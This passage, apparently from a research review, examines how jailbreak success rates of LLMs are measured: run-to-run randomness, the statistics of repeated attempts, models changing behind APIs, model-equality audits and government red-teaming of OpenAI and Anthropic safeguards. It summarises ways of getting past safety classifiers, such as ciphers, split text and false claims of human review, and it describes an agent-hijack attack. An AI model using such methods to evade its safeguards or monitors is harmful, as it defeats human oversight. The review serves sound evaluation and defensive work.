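At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of requests, but the label on its replies changed for just 9.2%. Counting differences in the text would therefore greatly overstate how unstable its safety decisions were. Some of the label changes were minor. When Larsen merged partial help with full compliance, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, and when he merged it with refusal instead, the share fell to 11.4%.

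Instability was most common in requests where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Larsen counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of 20 replies agree. By this measure, almost 90% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Higher temperature didn't make the models more compliant overall. Average compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), perhaps because some replies were too incoherent to count as help.

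These models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers agreed. At a temperature of 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent on 50% of questions and a 70-billion-parameter one on 94%. This result may not carry over to refusals, because borderline harmful requests lack the clear right answers that exam questions have.

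The 8-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy was also stable, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between runs, because random changes on individual questions largely cancelled out. An attack success rate (ASR) over many requests can be just as stable even when some requests succeed in one run and fail in another. A single run may then be enough to compare two models' averages, but not to decide that a particular request is safe.

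### Separating the model's randomness from the judge's

If an attack succeeds in one run and fails in the next, the model may have replied differently or the judge may have labeled the replies inconsistently. A tester can separate the two by saving the replies and having the judge label each one several times. Any differences between labels for the same reply come from the judge.

Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku as a judge at its default temperature of 1. For Qwen2.5, 154 requests produced five identical replies each, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. The judge therefore caused at least nine of the model's 81 label changes at temperature zero. With Llama-3.1-8B, this happened for only one of 643 requests, so testing the judge on one model's replies doesn't show how consistently it will label another's.

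The effect was much larger in the tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, where requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one cut the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge and not the target model. Changing the target's temperature moved the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, but this result is hard to interpret with only ten test prompts.

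If a judge calls a borderline reply harmful 90% of the time, a requirement of ten harmful verdicts out of ten will be met only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A judge at temperature zero avoids this variation, but it can be consistently wrong because, like a model tested at that setting, it picks its most likely output however uncertain it is. A fixed setting makes results easier to repeat, but checking whether they are right still requires comparison with human labels.

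### What repeated attempts add up to

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. The chance of at least one success is

$$P_N=1-(1-p)^N$$

Even a very small chance per attempt grows quickly.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
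| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it. Suppose a closed model refuses the same request 50 times in a row. The observed ASR is 0%, but *p* may still be well above zero. The largest value that is reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which 50 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

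$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If *p* really were 5.8%, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. In general, after *n* failed tests, the corresponding bound for an attacker with *N* attempts is

$$P_N\le 1-0.05^{N/n}$$

If a tester sees no successes, an attacker who makes the same number of attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, at the 95% confidence level. To bring the bound for 20 attempts down to 5%, the tester would need almost 1,200 failures in a row. These are upper limits, and the true chance may be zero. But a result of "no successes in 50 attempts" is consistent with both a model that never complies and one that complies at least once for most people who try 20 times.

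Observing one success is almost as uninformative as observing none. For nonzero results, Monteuuis and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which remains accurate when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. One success in 50 attempts gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10.5% per attempt, which corresponds to a 7% to 89% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

### When the attempts are not independent

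The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable when the same request is sent in a new conversation each time to an unchanged model at a normal temperature, but they fail in several common situations.

At temperature zero, 50 refusals may be 50 copies of one answer, in which case they count as a single observation. A provider may also store replies and return them again, which is one reason Pinhanez and colleagues used only open models. If the provider changes the model partway through or suspends the account after a dozen suspicious requests, the probability being estimated, *p*, changes during the test.

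Putting an average ASR into the formula is a more serious mistake. Suppose the average over 100 requests is 2%. If every request has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, an attacker with 20 attempts per request will succeed on about 33% of them. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, 20 attempts still succeed on only 2%. Because the average is the same in both cases, a tester has to repeat each request to tell them apart.

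Hofer and colleagues' universal injections had an average success rate of 4.7% on GPT-5. If every trial had succeeded independently at that rate, 69% of cases would have broken at least once in 24 trials, apparently the number run per case. Only 30.0% did, probably because the injections worked fairly often on some tasks and almost never on others.

The correct calculation first finds the chance of failure for each request and then averages:

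$$P_N=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]$$

Monteuuis and colleagues describe SABER, a method from other researchers that can predict the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 attempts from about 100 samples. It assumes that *p*, the chance that a given request succeeds on one attempt, follows a beta distribution across requests, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If a request never succeeded in those samples, its *p* could be zero or 1%, so the prediction depends on the assumed curve.

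Repeated attempts also add less information about the overall ASR than their number suggests. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues give as

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho(m-1)$$

Here *m* is the number of attempts per request, and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one request are. With ten requests, five attempts each and a *ρ* of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so the 50 results give about as much information as 12 independent ones. If all 50 attempts fail, the upper bound on the average ASR is about 22%, compared with 5.8% for 50 independent results. Monteuuis and colleagues count each combination of prompt and run as a separate observation, so their error margins are probably too narrow.

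### One success or a rate

An attacker who wants instructions for a crime can discard 99 refusals and keep the one useful answer, so the relevant number is the chance of at least one success within a realistic number of attempts. An evaluator who compares two models or checks whether an update helped needs the success rate per attempt, with a margin of error, because almost any model will eventually fail at least once if sampled enough times.

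The two purposes can lead to opposite impressions of the same model. If a request succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but all ten succeed only about six times in a million. Monteuuis and colleagues prefer the stricter count because a jailbreak that always works is more dangerous than one that works by chance. This makes sense for assessing the risk posed by a criminal who plans to sell a jailbreak or gets only one chance to plant an injection, but it hides most of the risk posed by a patient individual user.

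Larsen's advice on sample sizes also relies on majority labels, which can hide occasional harmful replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, one reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies in 92.5% of cases, and using three replies raised this to 95%. But a request that gets full compliance in 3 of 20 replies still counts as refused under a majority vote, even though someone who sent it ten times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

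He also calculated how many queries an attacker would need. The median was two among the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request that produced at least one compliant reply in 20 attempts. Because it excludes the other combinations, the median describes the requests that models resisted least, not a typical request.

With a limited budget, a tester also has to choose between more requests and more repeats. Repeats make an average only slightly more precise. One statistical analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite found that going from one repeat to 20 raised a standard measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. But repeats are the only way to find rare failures on a particular request, which can matter most for catastrophic misuse. A sensible design would send many requests a few times each, then repeat the most dangerous ones and those with mixed results hundreds or thousands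 of times.

That second stage is impractical for a closed model. Showing that a request succeeds less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 consecutive failures. Doing this for 100 requests would take about 300,000 harmful queries, and the provider may suspend the account long before then. Monteuuis and colleagues sent closed models only harmless prompts because they believed that systematic jailbreak tests would probably break the providers' terms of service.

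## Replications and audits over time: models that change without notice

A tester who sends the same request thousands of times can measure precisely how often a closed model complies, but the result applies only to the system running at the time. Someone who repeats the test a few months later with the same prompts and model name may reach a different system and have no way to tell.

### What a model name refers to

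Customers name a model in each request, and the provider decides which system that name refers to. Whether anyone can repeat an old test depends on which of four situations applies.

| Situation | What the customer sees | What happens to an old result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving name | A general name that the provider can point at a newer version | It describes whichever version the name led to on the day of the test |
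| Dated snapshot | A name for one fixed version, which the provider promises not to alter | Others can check it while the snapshot is on offer |
| Unannounced change in serving | The same name as before | It may no longer hold, even if the weights are the same |
| Retired model | An error message | Nobody outside the company can check it |

Changes to how a model is served include new software, a different hidden prompt, a new filter, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run.

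A safety result can become outdated within weeks if a developer points the same API name at a new version of the model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that OpenAI could point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both results may be correct, but a reader who knew only one would be wrong about the model on the other date.

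Dated snapshots allow a cleaner comparison, such as the one Sitawarin and colleagues made between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the provider may promise to keep only the model unchanged, not the safeguards around it. Within two days of Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic changed how one of the model's safeguards worked. The provider also decides when to retire a snapshot, which sets a deadline for repeating the test.

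### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In the best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sent both versions of each model the same questions on eight tasks, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce random variation.

Two of the tasks were mathematical. In one, the model had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. In the other, it had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

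| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers to the happy-number questions changed between the two versions. Repeating the questions on the same version changed only 2.8% of answers for one version and 7.0% for the other, so random variation between runs seems far too small to explain the difference.

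The findings on sensitive questions bear more directly on robustness. According to the newsletter article *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, the rate of helpful replies to such questions from OpenAI's GPT-4 fell to 5% in the three months to June, while the rate from its GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%.

ChatLog, which automatically recorded ChatGPT's replies over time, found smaller shifts. Performance on common benchmarks mostly changed by less than 5%.

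### Changes in ability and changes in behaviour

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting less intelligent. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) objected that it did not show a loss of ability. They explain in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a chatbot acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training that the company doesn't repeat. A little further training can change how it uses those abilities in reply to a particular prompt.

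On the prime-number task, a change in GPT-4's behavior looked like a loss of capability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". When they tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, the apparent decline disappeared.

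Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added composite numbers, and a large drop remained. But most of it came from a change in how GPT-4 answered. The prompt asked the model to work step by step. In March, its replies averaged 638 characters and usually included the working. In June, they averaged 4 characters, just enough for a bare "No", and the model called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0% between the two months. About three quarters of the 33-point drop was therefore associated with the missing working. The coding task had a similar problem, because it checked only whether the reply ran as code without editing, not whether the code was correct. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

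The objection is sound for claims about intelligence, but changes in behaviour still matter when measuring robustness. A refusal is a behaviour, and further training that changes how a model formats an answer can also change when it refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the June version needed slightly different prompts to show the same ability. The same could be true of jailbreaks, so that an old prompt fails on a model that a reworded one still breaks. The software developer Simon Willison doubted that ChatGPT was getting worse, but he said in a news report at the time, and repeated on his blog (2023), that the missing release notes might be the bigger story.

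### An attack that stopped working

An attempt to repeat a well-known jailbreak result ran into the same problem. The original work used GCG to build gibberish suffixes on open models, then sent them to closed ones. About two months later, *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper about a defence that queries the model with several randomly altered copies of each prompt, reported a partial replication. The researchers ran the original GCG code to produce suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Llama-2 and sent them to five closed models.

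| Target | Original ASR, suffixes from Vicuna | Replication, suffixes from Vicuna | Replication, suffixes from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 28.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude 1 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 31.7% | 24.9% | 27.9% |

The GPT-4 result clearly failed to replicate. The PaLM-2 result is less clear, and the paper describes it as a partial failure in one place and a loose match in another. The researchers thought it most plausible that OpenAI and Google had patched their models, but they had no direct evidence. They ran the test only once, partly because of OpenAI's usage limits. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reprints the replication.

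Chance could explain the gap for PaLM-2 but is unlikely to explain the one for GPT-4. If each test used 100 independent requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points for PaLM-2, roughly the size of the gap, and 5 points for GPT-4, where the gap is 29 points. But the requests may not be independent. Ball and colleagues found that some GCG suffixes transfer far better than others, so the original researchers may have had an unusually good suffix, or the replicators a poor one.

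### Explanations that look the same from outside

Besides chance, GPT-4's fall has at least three possible causes, and they predict different results in tests that an outsider could run.

| Explanation | Published suffixes | New GCG suffixes | Readable jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for the published strings | Fail | Mostly still work | Still work |
| New filter against gibberish | Fail | Fail | Still work |
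| More robust model | Fail | Fail | Work less often |
| Chance | Success varies with the suffix | Success varies with the suffix | No change |

The replicators made their own suffixes, so blocking the exact published strings would not have stopped them. Any of a filter, broader training against gibberish or a generally more robust model could have produced the 5.6%.

*SmoothLLM* includes a later comparison on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that fixes the harmful requests, the stored attack prompts and the judge. GCG's gibberish prompts succeeded on 1% of requests on GPT-4 but still on 34% on GPT-3.5. PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on 50% on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was not robust to jailbreaks in general. Adding a filter that rejects improbable text reduced GCG's success on GPT-4 to 0%, but PAIR's only to 43%. These results would fit a hidden filter of this kind at OpenAI, further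 training on gibberish prompts, or a GPT-4 that had never been very vulnerable to GCG.

Both studies counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. An update that taught GPT-4 to decline confusing prompts with a listed phrase, instead of rambling, would therefore also lower the attack success rate, even if the model gave no harmful help before or after. The same problem arose in the coding task, where a change in format looked like a change in ability.

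If the same suffixes had worked on a fixed March snapshot in July and failed on it in September, a change in the weights could not have been the reason. But the appendix listing model versions gives exact download pages for Vicuna and Llama-2 and no version for any of the five closed models.

### Patches and the measurement of progress

Rando and colleagues accept that patches protect users, whether the developer adds a filter or trains the model further against a specific attack. But they object that outside researchers can then no longer confirm that a behaviour persists across versions or compare defences on a fixed target, so they can't measure whether the field is making progress.

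In a hypothetical case, attack A succeeds on 60% of requests in January, and the provider patches it. In June, attack A succeeds on 5% of requests and a new attack B succeeds on 60%. The provider can report that attack A's success rate fell from 60% to 5%, although an attacker using attack B does as well as before. A paper introducing attack B can report that it succeeds twelve times as often as attack A, although the two might have done equally well in January. Both reports are true, but neither is a fair measure of robustness.

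In image research, the defended model stayed the same, so the results of earlier attacks still held. When a provider patches a model behind an API, published attacks look weaker over time, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that decline would carry over to unpublished attacks.

Responsible disclosure protects users but makes replication harder. Researchers usually warn a company before they publish, and the company may have fixed the vulnerability by the time anyone reads the paper. For example, Google restricted its fine-tuning service after Labunets and colleagues reported their attack. If someone then tries to repeat the attack and fails, they learn that the fix works against that attack, but not whether the original results were correct.

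The argument applies mainly to outsiders. A company can keep its old versions and run every new attack on all of them, which would show whether later models resist attacks invented after their release. If it publishes the results, readers have to trust its choice of attacks.

### Testing whether two APIs serve the same model

Outsiders can at least test whether a system has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical question, which is whether two samples come from the same distribution:

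1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from a trusted reference, and ten from the API under test.
3. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
4. Combine these counts into a distance between the two samples.
5. Shuffle the replies at random between the two groups many times and recompute the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the systems differ.

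The distance in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Writing *k* for the number of matching positions, *P* for the reference and *Q* for the API,

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k]+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

The first two terms measure how alike the replies are within each sample, and the last measures how alike they are across the samples. If both samples come from the same system, the terms cancel out.

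The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of open models. It was much lower against the mildest kind of quantisation, which halves the number of digits used to store each weight. The test also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages, so training on one subject changed the model's replies on another. A test with harmless prompts might therefore detect a safety patch that retrains the model, but it would not detect a new filter that acts only on harmful requests.

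Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 as different from the weights that Meta had published. One service's replies were about as far from the real Llama-3-8B's as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the output. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed. According to the paper, the company didn't see the research before publication.

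Another method needs fewer requests to the API but more work on the auditor's own computer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, collect one reply per prompt from the API and many from a local copy of the model. The local copy gives each reply a score *s* for how unexpected its tokens are. The auditor then finds where the API's reply ranks among the *m* local ones:

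$$r=\frac{\#\{j:\ s_j<s\}+U\cdot\#\{j:\ s_j=s\}}{m}$$

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model as the auditor, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the values bunch together across many prompts, the models differ. Zhu and colleagues report that this test beat the MMD test in every setting they tried, including one where the provider had added a hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the audit and use the real model to answer it. But the auditor must have the weights, so the test can't be used on closed models.

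### False alarms from honest providers

Both methods have trouble when providers serve the right model with their own quantisation or software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the MMD test's power to detect quantised versions of smaller models was below 20% and usually near 5%, which is what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would achieve by chance. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model, which it attributes to differences in the software that runs them.

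*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, raised the threshold for an alarm to allow for honest differences in temperature, system prompt and other settings. At that threshold, neither the MMD test nor the rank test ever detected a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model. The company's own method finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that still look very unlikely. It did much better, but it also missed one substitute model, and the company had adapted the rival methods itself.

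Long conversations also cause false alarms. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a model's replies depend on earlier turns. Gemma-3-27B, asked for a random digit, mostly chose 3 in a new conversation and 7 in a long one. When Tian compared replies from long conversations with a reference from new ones, the MMD test wrongly rejected each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repetitions. Tian instead proposes sending the same conversation to the official API at about the same time and checking whether the suspect reply stands out among the official ones. In tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, an old reference from single prompts therefore can't show whether the model has changed.

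### Fingerprints from facts and tools

Other researchers look for traits that survive changes in wording. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Almost every model answers questions about common facts correctly, and none answers consistently about very obscure ones. For some questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. The auditor collects such questions through the official API, measures how often the official model contradicts its own earlier answers, and checks whether the suspect service disagrees with those answers significantly more often. In the four models that *KBF* examines closely, the original model repeated its answers 84% to 93% of the time, and other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

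*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's habits as an agent by offering it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and recording which one it picks. A hidden system prompt changes the wording of a reply much more than the choice of tool. When system prompts were added to genuine copies of five open models, the *AgentProv* test raised a false alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the MMD test and 53% for the rank test.

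The table gives the main error rates and costs. The figures come from different experiments and don't rank the methods.

| Method | Trusted reference | Differences detected | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Replies from a trusted copy | Median 77.4% | 5% by design | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | The weights | All 630 pairs of different models in the tests by Wang and colleagues | 2 of 36 in the same tests | One API request per prompt |
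| *API-TAIL* | The weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests diverted | At most 6.9% per honest service | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU |
| Facts (Fang and colleagues) | The official API | All 155 substitutions | 0 of 16 | About $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, after the questions are ready |
| Tool choices (Wang and colleagues) | The weights or the official API | All 630 pairs | 0 of 36 without added prompts | 1,000 requests per service |
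| Same conversation (Tian) | The official API, at the same time | 81% after four replies | 5.6% | 16 reference requests, about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Some of the perfect scores rest on few trials. With no false alarms in 16 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (95% confidence bound).

These fingerprints identify a model but don't show whether its safety behaviour has changed. Training a model to refuse one more kind of jailbreak would probably have little effect on its recall of obscure facts or its preferences in calendar programs, so the fingerprint would still match even though the attack success rate had changed.

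### No reference for the developer's own API

Each of these methods needs a reference the auditor trusts, such as the published weights for an open model or the developer's own API for a closed model sold by a reseller. The methods are useful in the reseller case. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 services on six resale platforms as inconsistent with the official version, most of them selling expensive closed models.

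When the developer is the only seller, outsiders can compare its API only with the same API on an earlier date. Gao and colleagues also propose this use of their test, which can show that the system has changed since then. The test can't show whether the earlier system was the one the developer described, or whether the change came from a safety patch, a cheaper way of running the model or a new hidden prompt. Knowing that the system changed between two dates still helps anyone comparing attack success rates from those dates.

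Regular monitoring needs a strict threshold. An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the model never changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also criticises earlier drift studies for not stating how small a change they could have detected. Without that figure, a report of "no drift" may only mean that the test was too coarse.

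### Keeping old results useful

Researchers can make a test of a closed model easier to check later by recording the exact model name, test dates, settings and attack budget. They can also save the full replies, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did for all their prompts, so that others can apply a better judge years later, even after the model has been retired. Saved replies from the original GCG tests on GPT-4 would show whether the reported successes were really harmful answers. But nobody can use an archive to try a stronger attack, because that requires new replies from the model. A public archive of working jailbreaks also helps criminals and gives providers a list of strings to block.

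Testers can also rerun older attacks on the same days as the new one. This at least partly avoids the mistake in the invented example, though the provider may still have patched the older attacks. They can also run everything on an open model, which stays the same. If the results on that model change between two rounds, the cause is the tester's own software, attacker model or judge. A cheap equality test with harmless prompts, run on the first and last day, can reveal some of the changes made during a long study.

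None of this restores a model the company has withdrawn. The fixed research versions that Schwinn and colleagues proposed would help most, because other teams could attack the same system with methods that didn't exist when the first team tested it. Such a version couldn't receive later patches, so anyone with access could use every jailbreak published since its release. A company would therefore have good reason to offer it only to vetted testers.

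## Evaluations by outsiders with special access

Developers give a few selected outsiders more access to a closed model than any customer gets. Most published cases involve two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Non-profit groups and paid contractors do similar work. Special access avoids several problems of testing through an ordinary account, but the public learns about most of the results from the developers.

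### What selected testers receive

A customer who sees an attack fail usually can't tell which part of the system stopped it. A tester who can switch the filters off can measure each part separately.

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they had given the institutes. The table compares the lists in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

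| Access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Yes | Yes |
| Model versions without some or all safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Details of how the safeguards work | Yes | Yes |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Yes | Not listed |
| Live scores from the filters | Not listed | Yes |
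| Account bans switched off | Yes | Not listed |
| Fine-tuning, token probabilities, gradients or weights | Not listed | Not listed |

The testers may have had access that isn't listed, but both companies were advertising their openness and had little reason to leave out anything impressive.

Evaluators can use a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse, which developers call "helpful-only", to see what the model could do for someone whose jailbreak worked perfectly. This version might also help them write attacks, since outsiders normally lack a cooperative attacker model as capable as the target.

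### Three months of attacks on OpenAI's safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

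OpenAI says the testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. The testers also found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring models, both by hand and with automated attacks. By the end they could apparently still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many moderation alarms along the way.

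OpenAI expects that so many alarms would get a real attacker banned, but it had switched bans off for UK AISI's test. UK AISI could also read the monitors' reasoning. A criminal without these advantages would find some of the test's results much harder to reproduce.

The published account gives no attack success rate, number of attempts or hours of work. It reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but gives no before-and-after figures. Some numbers are available for a separate test of ChatGPT Agent by OpenAI's own network of testers. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with relevant PhDs made 110 attack attempts, and 16 of the attempts exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. That is about 15%, but readers can't compare this rate with results on a standard test set because the experts chose their own attacks.

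### An attack through the software around the model

CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI gave the team early access so that it could learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

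A test of the language model alone would have missed this attack, which relied on flaws in ordinary software as well as a weakness in the AI. CAISI attacked the released product, so its expertise and knowledge of the design probably mattered more than any hidden setting. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on, and outsiders can no longer repeat the attack because the company has fixed the flaws.

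### Live scores from Anthropic's filters

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They first developed attacks on a model with no protection, then refined them against increasingly strong defences. They could also see the scores that the filters gave to their prompts, which serve the same purpose as logprobs in a query attack.

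Anthropic describes several kinds of weakness:

- Text that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content could get past an early classifier completely.
- Ciphers and swapped characters could hide a harmful request.
- Testers could split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent in a longer passage.
- One universal jailbreak encoded the harmful exchange in a way that the filters missed, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards because a patch for that one attack would not have fixed the underlying problem.
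- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

These findings confirm that secret filters can have serious holes that an informed attacker will find. The early versions were weak, but the findings do not show how strong the later ones are, because Anthropic does not say how often each attack worked, how long it took to develop, or how well it works against the filters now in use.

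### How much time testers get

The UK institute sometimes needs much less than three months. In 2026 it tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, finding it took about six hours of testing.

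The result isn't directly comparable with the work on biological safeguards, which involved different models and filters. It is easy to interpret, though, because a success counts even if it takes six hours.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tools and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Longer tests cause delay, and the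 developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release something different from what the evaluators saw.

### No public record of gradient access

There is no public record of an outsider computing gradients on a closed frontier model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, even as a pilot. The closest forms of access they list are supervised fine-tuning, some control over token sampling, and logprobs. They worked from public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

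The testers in all the special-access tests described above therefore had far more access than a customer, but less than anyone who downloads an open model.

### The case for more than queries

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss important failures. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. And when a query does expose a fault, it reveals little about the cause, which makes a lasting repair harder.

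White-box access would allow tests that look for faults inside the model. One kind, a latent-space attack, changes the model's activations rather than its input text. Because activations are continuous, the attacker can use gradients on them much as PGD does on pixels. A model that withstands this should also withstand many prompts that nobody has thought of. Another kind uses interpretability, the study of what a model's internal values represent. For example, an auditor might worry that a chatbot flatters its users' political views. Queries only let the auditor collect replies and look for flattery, but access to activations lets the auditor check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it can't easily tailor its answers to them.

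Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare current practice to biology without a microscope. They add that gradients can help find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase has almost no chance of typing it by accident.

Casper and colleagues also say that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones. This is true of images but less so of text, as the experiments on open models showed, and Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive on language models. A tester of a closed model probably loses mainly the ability to use latent-space attacks and other kinds of tampering.

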